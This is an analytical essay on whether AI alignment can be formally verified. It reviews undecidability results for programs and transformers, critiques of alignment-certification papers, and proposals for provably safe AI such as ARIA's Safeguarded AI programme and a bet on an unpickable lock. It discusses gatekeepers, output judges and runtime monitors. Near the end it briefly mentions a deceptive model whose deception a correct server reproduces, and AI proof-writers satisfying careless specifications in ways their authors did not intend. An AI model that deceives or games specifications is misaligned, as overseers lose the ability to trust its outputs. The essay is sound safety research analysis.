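Some systems can't be verified even with unlimited computing time. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers only behaviour, not properties of a program's description. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that an algorithm can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

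No verifier can decide for every program whether it ever prints a certain password. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes, by checking a second program that runs P silently and then prints the password. The second program prints the password only if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct argument. An AI system could contain a copy of the verifier and run it on its own code. If the verdict is "safe", the system prints the password, and if it is "unsafe", the system prints nothing, so the verifier is wrong either way.

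These arguments work only if the system can run any program, including P or the verifier. A feedforward network can't, because it performs a fixed amount of computation on each input. Melo and colleagues note that if its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Adding a loop removes the limit on computation. A language model that writes until it produces an end-of-text token may never stop, and the same is true of an agent that keeps calling the model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a recent proof that idealized transformers can run any program if they write out intermediate steps.

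Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Melo and colleagues reply that this helps little in practice, since one megabit of memory already allows about 2^1,000,000 states. They propose forcing the system to stop after a set number of steps, which makes its properties decidable, though checking them may still take a lot of computation.

### Transformers with long inputs and limited precision

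Whether a transformer can be verified depends on how long its inputs may be and how precisely it calculates. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether any input makes a given transformer output 1. That output could represent any behaviour that a developer wants to rule out.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether some input makes it output 1, if inputs can have any length. Their proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must fill a triangle of some size, starting and ending with given tiles and following rules for which tiles may be neighbours. The rows can record the successive steps of any program, so no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether the puzzle has a solution. For any set of tiles, they construct a four-layer transformer that reads the tiles as a list, computes each tile's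 row and column, and uses attention to compare it with its neighbours. The transformer outputs 1 exactly if the triangle follows the rules, so an algorithm that could decide whether some input produces a 1 would also decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

To do this, the transformer must keep track of positions in an arbitrarily long list, which it can't do with a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that, for a common way of encoding positions, if any input makes a fixed-precision transformer output 1, then some input of at most exponential length does too, so a search can stop at that length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a different fixed-precision model, in which each position attends to only one other. These transformers can count up to 2^(2^N), a number with 309 digits for N = 10, and the shortest input that triggers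 an output can be similarly long.

| Input length | Precision | Is there an algorithm? | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the length | No | – |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Yes | Exponential or doubly exponential time, depending on the model |
| Limited | Any | Yes | NP-complete, relative to the length limit |

Sälzer and colleagues proved their undecidability and hardness results for a form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. They left open whether the results hold for softmax, which language models normally use. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a 2026 proof that the same problem is also undecidable for softmax transformers with two layers and no positional information. The one-layer case is still open.

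A single run of a deployed language model belongs in the last row, because the model's context window limits the length of the input. The problem is therefore decidable, but it is still hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 full-length prompts.

### An argument that alignment can't be certified

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint posted in March and revised in May, argues that no one can formally certify alignment over open-ended inputs. The argument starts with a mathematically defined score between 0 and 1 for how aligned a system is. A system counts as aligned if its score is close enough to 1. A verifier receives the system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". Ideally, the verifier would be sound (it certifies only aligned systems), complete (it certifies every aligned system) and tractable (it finishes in polynomial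 time).

Agarwal assumes that the systems include ReLU networks of any size and, for the undecidability results, transformers that can run any program. Agarwal also assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on those inputs but have different alignment scores, so no finite set of inputs is enough to determine every system's score.

The first theorem, which Agarwal calls the semantic barrier, is that a verifier can't have all three properties. It relies on NP-completeness for ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program.

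Agarwal's claim about ReLU networks is too broad. It covers every non-trivial property of behaviour, as Rice's theorem does for programs, but no such theorem exists for feedforward networks. "The output for the input 0 is positive" is a non-trivial property, and it can be checked by running the network once. For programs in general, the same property is undecidable because the run may never end. The claim holds for properties that can encode a problem like 3-SAT, and a realistic definition of alignment would probably be at least that hard to verify.

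Agarwal's second theorem, the statistical barrier, is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete because it can try only finitely many inputs. In the example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. Suppose the verifier tests it at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give identical answers, although only the first is aligned, so a sound verifier must reject both. More tests can narrow the untested gaps, but n tests always leave one at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems could lie inside it.

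This proof doesn't support the theorem as stated. Agarwal defines the verifier as receiving the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05. A verifier that does this is sound, complete and fast. The proof counts only the inputs a verifier tries, which suits an outsider who can query a model but not see its weights. Most of the verifiers in the competition read the weights, and their proofs cover infinitely many inputs without trying each one.

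Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if all NP problems had fast algorithms. But an algorithm could then read the weights of any ReLU network and quickly decide whether a linear property holds for every input in a region.

An experiment in the paper has the same problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 on a square region. A method that computes rough intervals layer by layer could prove this for up to 49% of the region. For the whole region, it could prove only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap the second theorem predicts, but a simpler explanation is that the intervals are loose. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false on part of the region. If so, no sound verifier could prove it for the whole region.

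The overall conclusion, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, follows from the first theorem alone wherever that theorem holds. It also applies to much simpler properties, including the kind that researchers check on ACAS Xu. It concerns a single procedure that must judge every system correctly, so it doesn't rule out a certificate for a particular system, although the paper's title suggests that it does. For example, Agarwal's proof uses a system that always outputs 1 as an example of an aligned system, and that system is easy to certify.

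### A question that a trusted system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

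In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer, and its task is to judge whether programs finish. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on its own code to check whether it will finish. If A answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because that answer would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove it. A can't give this correct answer, so it isn't an AGI by their definition.

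The conclusion follows from the definitions, but the human's proof assumes that A is safe, and that assumption may itself rest on a proof about A. The theorem therefore shows only that a safe system will be unable to answer some questions, and leaves open whether people can prove that a system is safe. Failing to answer a question constructed from its own code also seems a minor drawback if the system never makes a false claim. A successor to A could answer the question, although Panigrahy and Sharan point out that they could write a new program that the successor would fail on.

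Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, in which A has to decide whether a program runs for more than T steps. For one such program, a human has a short proof that it does, but A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost T steps. They acknowledge that these are worst cases, that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough in practice.

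### Systems designed to be provable

Agarwal contrasts AI with sorting algorithms, which people accept because someone has proved that they always put a list in order. But Rice's theorem applies to sorting too, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Programmers can still prove particular sorting programs correct because they choose programs they can reason about.

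Melo and colleagues make the same reply about AI. They stress that the impossibility concerns *arbitrary* systems, and propose building systems from parts and operations with proven properties. For example, if a network should output a probability but sometimes returns numbers below 0 or above 1, a final step can replace those numbers with 0 or 1 respectively. The property then holds for every input without anyone having to analyse the network.

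Melo and colleagues extend this idea to alignment by adding a judge, a program that checks each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default reply instead. As long as the network and the judge always finish running, every output satisfies the judge. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining one is the main difficulty. A judge that checks replies one at a time may miss harm that an agent causes over many steps.

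Restricting the architecture can also reduce the computation needed for verification. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that checking whether a transformer always avoids a given output is, in the worst case, about as hard as verifying a ReLU network, even with only two attention layers of one head each. But if every layer except the last attends only to a short window of neighbouring tokens, and the last has a single head, exact verification can take polynomial time for a fixed vocabulary. Somani's constructed circuit is a practical example of the same approach.

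Gumbau Mezquita objects that proofs about fixed systems are not enough for an AI that can rewrite itself, because it needs a guarantee that covers whatever it may become. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can recognize all the statements that hold for every finite system. But one computer with limited memory can hold only finitely many versions of a program, and its owners could require a proof for each new version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices because they make the system slower or less free to change. The sacrifices may well be large, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

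Nobody has proved that a useful general-purpose AI can be built this way either. Melo and colleagues show that there are infinitely many provable systems, but all of them could be too limited to be useful.

### A difference in kind or in cost?

In these theorems, the difficulty depends more on the system's computation than on how ambitious the property is. "Never prints this password" is a simple property, yet it is undecidable for programs in general. For ReLU networks, verification is NP-hard even when the property concerns a single output. An ambitious property, on the other hand, can be decidable. If someone could write a program that correctly judges whether any given reply is honest, then "every reply is honest" would be decidable for a model with a limited context window and limited reply length, although checking all the prompts would be infeasible.

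The difference in kind is therefore between systems with a fixed limit on their computation and systems without one. For systems with a limit, simple and open-ended properties, once specified, differ only in how much work it takes to verify them. Open-ended properties will usually take far more, because they involve long conversations and repeated actions. This is a reason to begin with short inputs, a fixed number of steps and a system designed to be verified.

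Open-ended properties also differ from simple ones in that nobody knows how to specify them, and the theorems don't address this. Agarwal assumes that a definition of alignment exists, and Melo and colleagues assume that a judge does. A faster verifier, or even a proof that all NP problems have fast algorithms, would not provide either.

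## Proposals for provably safe AI and the demand for a simpler demonstration

No theorem rules out a useful AI system designed so that its safety can be proved. Some researchers want to build much of the world's software, hardware and AI this way, so that even a very capable AI could act only within proven limits. Critics reply that researchers should first show that the method works on something simpler. One critic has bet $10,000 that nobody will produce a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked.

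### Proofs about plans, code and hardware

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro set out an ambitious plan for provably safe AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the group would need a proof at every stage. The design program would produce only molecules proven safe for humans, and data centres would run only AI programs certified as safe. DNA synthesizers and drones would also require proofs before operating.

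A powerful AI could search for these proofs, and people wouldn't have to trust it because a small program would check them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, describes a broader framework with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the AI's plan meets the specification.

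A water tank gives a simple example. In the world model, rain raises the water by at most 3 centimetres a minute, and a running pump lowers it by 4. The specification is that the level must stay below 100 centimetres. An AI proposes to run the pump whenever the level is at 90 or above. If the level is below 90, one minute of rain can't raise it to 93, and at 90 or above it falls by at least 1 centimetre a minute. A tank that starts below 90 therefore never reaches 93, so the rule meets the specification. The verifier can prove this without examining the AI that proposed the rule.

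The specification may also limit a probability. If the world model puts the chance of heavier rain at no more than 1 in 10,000 on any day, the same argument shows that the chance of the tank overflowing on any day is also at most 1 in 10,000.

Most of these proposals therefore avoid having to prove something about a trained network's weights, which is what verifiers such as Reluplex are built to do. *Provably Safe AI* summarizes Omohundro's July 2024 conversation with fellow supporter Ben Goldhaber. In the discussion under it, Omohundro says that an AI that can't produce a simpler program with a proof of its safety "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

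A proof can thus be about several different objects, and each leaves a different question open:

| Object of the proof | Example of a property | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or control rule | The tank never overflows | Is the world model accurate? |
| Software | A server never shows one customer another's data | Are the AI's replies harmful? |
| Hardware | A chip runs no program without a valid certificate | Did the factory build the chip as designed? |
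| Network weights | ACAS Xu never advises "clear of conflict" in a given range | Does following the advice prevent collisions? |

### How ARIA's programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027.

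ARIA originally divided the work into three parts. The first was a platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would use machine learning to help experts build these models and to train systems that a verifier could check. The third would use such a system in a critical setting where software controls a physical process.

The programme also had a political aim. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, successful demonstrations were meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI's output take effect only after verification.

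ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organization. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, so the abilities he wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be selected.

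ARIA later abandoned its planned second call for physical applications, though existing projects continued. It had aimed to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat interface. That approach makes most sense if dangerous AI isn't also available without the safeguards, and ARIA concluded that progress in AI had ruled out that possibility.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says the programme adopted the new thesis because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million now funds tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the programme aims to make society more resilient.

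A funding call that closed in July 2026 aimed to find the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify today. It had one track for teams that build and verify components and another for teams that attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems or radar sites, now that these connections use the internet instead of dedicated wires.

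These changes move the programme towards properties that are easier to specify. ARIA stopped the larger demonstrations for reasons of speed and politics before their results were known, so the changes don't show that proofs about physical systems are infeasible. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is no longer expected to show by 2027 that a gatekeeper can control the AI systems people worry about most.

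### Why such proofs don't already exist

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the lack of safety proofs for physical systems is evidence that such proofs are impractical. A proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make a dangerous virus, would be worth a lot of money even without any threat from advanced AI, so he would expect several to exist already if they were remotely practical. He says there are none for any engineered system operating in the physical world.

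He says this is because people can't model the relevant parts of the world precisely enough. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. Simulating a human body would involve about 36 trillion cells and require detailed data on the body's initial state.

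Verified software removes only some of the risk. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Since about half of these missions have failed, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

A commenter replied that Dickson addresses a harder problem than the proposals need to solve. The proposals include DNA synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. Suppose a machine must refuse every order that contains a sequence from a fixed list. A programmer could prove that the software enforces this rule, because the rule is about strings of letters. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a machine whose owner had replaced the software.

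The reply therefore supports the case for a useful product, but not the stronger claim that a synthesizer makes only DNA proven safe for humans. Dickson's argument against that claim is convincing.

It is less convincing as a general forecast. Proofs have been rare partly because they took so much expert labour, which may be the only reason a valuable proof does not exist. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, showed about a decade ago that verified software could protect real vehicles. Ammann notes that components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. If AI greatly reduces the labour needed, many more proofs may appear.

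Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help find proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification, which he considers the hardest parts. HACMS also fits his view, because the testers were trying to break into the software, and proving that software is secure doesn't show that a helicopter won't crash. The disagreement is mostly about which properties AI will make practical to prove. The successes so far are in software.

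### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software on random inputs, and supports formal verification as one method among several. He declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

In his 2024 talk, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a network with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. In his view, proving safety relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

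The tank example illustrates his point. If a storm raises the water by 6 centimetres a minute, the level still rises by 2 centimetres a minute with the pump on, and the tank overflows within about five minutes. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a world model that describes the rain incorrectly.

He adds that safety depends on the people and institutions around a system. In the online discussion, he challenges supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies biosecurity. He thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

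Omohundro answers the point about weights by not trying to verify them. He concedes much of the point about the world model. Mechanical engineers, for instance, have reliable rules for steel beams, but an adversary can invalidate those rules by interfering with a beam's manufacture. Formal models would therefore have to include such weaknesses, and any security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers. He thinks the laws of physics ultimately limit what an attacker can do, even a superintelligent one.

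Ammann's thesis also bears on the objection. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit. She proposes tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and programs that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs. In the tank, such a monitor would detect within a minute that the water was rising when the model predicted it would fall. It could then switch to a backup controller, such as one that opens an emergency drain. The guarantee would then also depend on the monitor and the drain.

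Moving the problem can be progress when the new problem is easier. An engineer can compare a limit of 3 centimetres a minute with years of rainfall records, which is much easier than working out what a controller with a million weights might do. In biology, the world model may be harder to check than the AI. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong for the DNA example and weaker for tanks, firewalls and other systems that people built and understand.

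He also doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at what it does best. Although he likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, he expects people to keep using networks for some tasks and face the risks. He argues that keeping AI as a tool doesn't help either, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out the answer.

Another commenter thought that demanding a proof for every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Omohundro argues that adversaries with powerful AI will find the flaws in whatever people leave unproven, so going without proofs may also do serious harm. He doesn't show that the loss of competitiveness would be acceptable.

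Not all supporters claim that a proof would be enough by itself. One compares the approach to Swiss cheese, with several layers of protection that have holes in different places. Another, a co-author, points out that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows another route, in which researchers use automated interpretability to extract an understandable policy from a network. The paper calls it an empirical question whether understandable world models or understandable policies are easier to create. Hatfield-Dodds, who also wants verification as part of a portfolio, disagrees with these supporters mainly about how much the proofs can contribute.

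### The wager on an unpickable lock

*Provably Safe AI* lists 14 projects, and number 8 is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and predicted that either nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lockpicker tried the lock.

The proof is conceivable because picking a lock depends on testing each pin separately. An ordinary lock has a row of pins, and the right key lifts each to the right height. With five pins and ten possible heights, there are 100,000 possible keys. But someone who can feel when a single pin is right can set the pins one at a time, which takes at most 5 × 10 = 50 tries. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach gives any information about the correct key.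 A designer would then have to prove that this holds for every tool and movement in a stated class.

Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter of the project, apparently Goldhaber. They agreed on these outcomes:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design, its proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three consistent copies exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
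| Someone succeeds in picking the lock | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| By the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts and failed | The supporter wins |
| It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody credible tried to pick one | Each gives half the stake to an agreed charity |

The lock must be impossible to pick, its design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and would-be lockpickers must be able to study the design in advance. Hatfield-Dodds insisted on three copies because a lock that someone can make only once isn't practical, and because a participant in a public challenge might damage one. They chose an arbiter from the team that runs the forum LessWrong, who expected to follow the team's majority vote.

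Leaving the neutral outcome aside, the supporter breaks even at a 1 in 11 chance of success, or about 9%. In a later comment, he put the probability of success below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start in the preceding six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work.

Even this small project has a specification problem. One commenter asked whether a custom device that opens the lock in some surprising way would count as a pick. Another imagined an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape. A third thought that defining picking soundly was a large part of the task and should be left to the arbiter. The condition about keys also complicates the definition. If a design has exactly a thousand keys and trying one takes ten seconds, an attacker can try them all in under three hours. The lock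 would open without any flaw in its mechanism, so the definition has to specify whether this counts as picking.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because experts defeat a verified lock, that would be strong evidence for his view, since they will have found a gap between the proof and the physical object. The evidence is weaker if he wins because nobody built one, since the project may have lacked money or interest. Omohundro declined to bet for a related reason. He says that these projects *should* happen, not that they will, and that he sees no huge barriers to them.

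A successful lock would also be limited evidence about AI. It would show that a proof about a physical design can hold against intelligent attackers, which is the claim Dickson finds least plausible. But a lock has only a few moving parts and a single function, and its designers would not need to define honesty or harm.

Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet against project 3, a library that would formally specify all the popular statistical and machine-learning methods and give provable bounds on their behaviour. He expected hardware variation to rule out non-trivial bounds. The bet they agreed on covers only the lock. To bet on the library, they would have had to define "non-trivial" and decide whether bounds like those from randomized smoothing count. These are informative for large image classifiers, but they assume exact arithmetic and hold only with a stated confidence.

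### The case for starting with simple properties

Both sides would learn something from a small demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds treats the lock as a small-scale test of the whole approach, and the supporters' own list of projects includes similar tests. Project 6 is to show that an adversary with specified abilities can't force a system into a specified unsafe condition. Project 13 is to build small networks of devices, such as provably secure cameras, as evidence that the approach is feasible. Ammann hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will change what engineers and regulators think is achievable.

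Hatfield-Dodds also complains that many papers claim too much for formal verification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and introduces it as a guarantee that AI systems and their infrastructure behave "exactly as intended". A proof guarantees only the properties in its specification, and the agenda later says that verification can't eliminate all risks. Overclaiming is easier to notice when the task is concrete. If the same promise were made about a lock, someone would soon ask what counts as picking and whether the physical lock matches its design.

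Omohundro gives another reason to begin modestly. A commenter objected that proving a voting system correctly implemented was much less ambitious than making society safe from superhuman AI. Omohundro answered that only the first stage was so modest, and that the later stages depend on it. For example, people can't rely on an automatic contract if an attacker can break the hardware that enforces it.

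Another argument for starting with simple properties is that they help a field agree on what counts as evidence, though none of these writers makes it explicitly. The organizers of the annual verification competition had to decide when a counterexample is valid and how to treat rounding. They could settle these questions because everyone could run the same small network and see whether an output crossed a limit. People arguing over whether an AI is aligned would face the same questions about rounding and software, and would also disagree about what "aligned" means.

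### The case against waiting for them

The commenter who objected to Omohundro's modest first stage had worked on provable security in cryptography. He says it took decades to define concepts there that seem much simpler than the AI-driven attacks Omohundro wants to define. He argued that systems that count votes correctly don't stop anyone from using AI to make a biological weapon, and he didn't see how proofs about such systems could replace a pause in AI development. Researchers could prove many simple properties and still make little progress on specification, the hardest part.

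This objection is right about voting systems but too strong as a general rule. The lock has a clear purpose, yet people still disagree about its specification. The ACAS Xu properties were even simpler, and researchers who proved one could still ask whether it described what they wanted. Simple cases give researchers practice in finding missing conditions, but little practice in defining a concept such as deception.

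Success with simpler demonstrations may also not transfer to harder cases. Dickson expects formal methods to keep making cars and drones safer and AI software more reliable, but he considers the absence of bugs very different from good behaviour in a messy world. On this view, ten verified programs would be little evidence that a proof could cover a conversation with a person. The compact proofs for Max-of-K networks are a partial example among neural networks, because the method worked there but led ARC to doubt that it would scale.

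Time is another concern. *Provably Safe AI* takes seriously a forecast that human-level AI is likely by 2027, and recommends preparing for powerful AI tools rather than putting a lot of effort into building systems with today's tools. A team might spend a year on a safe industrial controller that an AI could write and verify in an afternoon two years later. It would then make more sense for now to improve specifications and the languages for writing them, so that people know what to ask for when the tools arrive.

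By May 2026, part of this forecast looked accurate. ARIA had stopped paying for specialized machine learning because general models were improving quickly. But the document also described a hopeful scenario in which groups would adapt a model in 2025 to generate verified replacements for existing software, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Ammann still says that the ability to verify software is not keeping pace with the ability to write it.

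Short timelines don't clearly favour ambitious properties. Dalrymple gave them as a reason for choosing cybersecurity, since results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* estimated that its full plan would need a five-to-ten-year effort like the Manhattan Project, even with help from powerful AI. He worried most about replacing physical infrastructure and changing how programmers work. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of the work, but conceded that the human response is the biggest uncertainty and may come only after a disaster.

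### Proving the software around a model

The most practical objection to starting with simple properties of networks is that verifying simple properties of other software may be useful sooner. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that AI agents able to write proofs will let engineers verify many components that were previously too expensive to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends work on proofs for code that AI writes, for the software that connects a model to its tools, and for containment measures. It also states that current methods can't give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

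Several projects have moved in this direction. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), an issue of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, announces a shift towards AI security. ARIA is funding Keystone, a project on the programs that run language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a fault in these programs could interrupt a service that businesses and governments depend on, or leak information between customers whose requests share a processor.

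Keystone already has a clear specification, an unusual advantage for a large software system. A transformer computes its next token as a defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof would show that the program computes this function correctly and keeps customers separate, without anyone having to define a good answer.

Such a proof would help connect the mathematical description of a network to the program that runs it. Jia and Rinard found exceptions to supposedly complete proofs where the two differ. To cover those failures, Keystone's specification would have to define the rounding and the order of operations, or at least limit how far the computed values may depart from the exact ones. The proof could then support later proofs about the weights, which would apply to the deployed program as well as to the equations.

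But if a model is deceptive, a server that runs it correctly will reproduce the deception. Proofs about the surrounding software can guarantee limits on which files the model reads, which machines it contacts and whose data it sees. They don't establish that its advice is honest or rule out harmful actions within those limits.

AI-written proofs also create a new way for a specification to fail, because an AI can satisfy a careless specification in a way its author didn't want. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, since the AI has to show that its code is correct in every case. But if a firewall's specification requires only that no unauthorized message gets through, a firewall that blocks all messages meets it. An engineer would notice that within minutes, but a similar omission in a specification of several thousand lines could go unnoticed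 for years.

Ammann lists the reliability of the AI agents among the programme's open questions. People can check the agents' proofs without trusting the agents, but how much the agents can contribute still depends on how aligned they are. She asks whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. People who use AI to write or explain specifications need at least a partial answer to that question before the proof begins.
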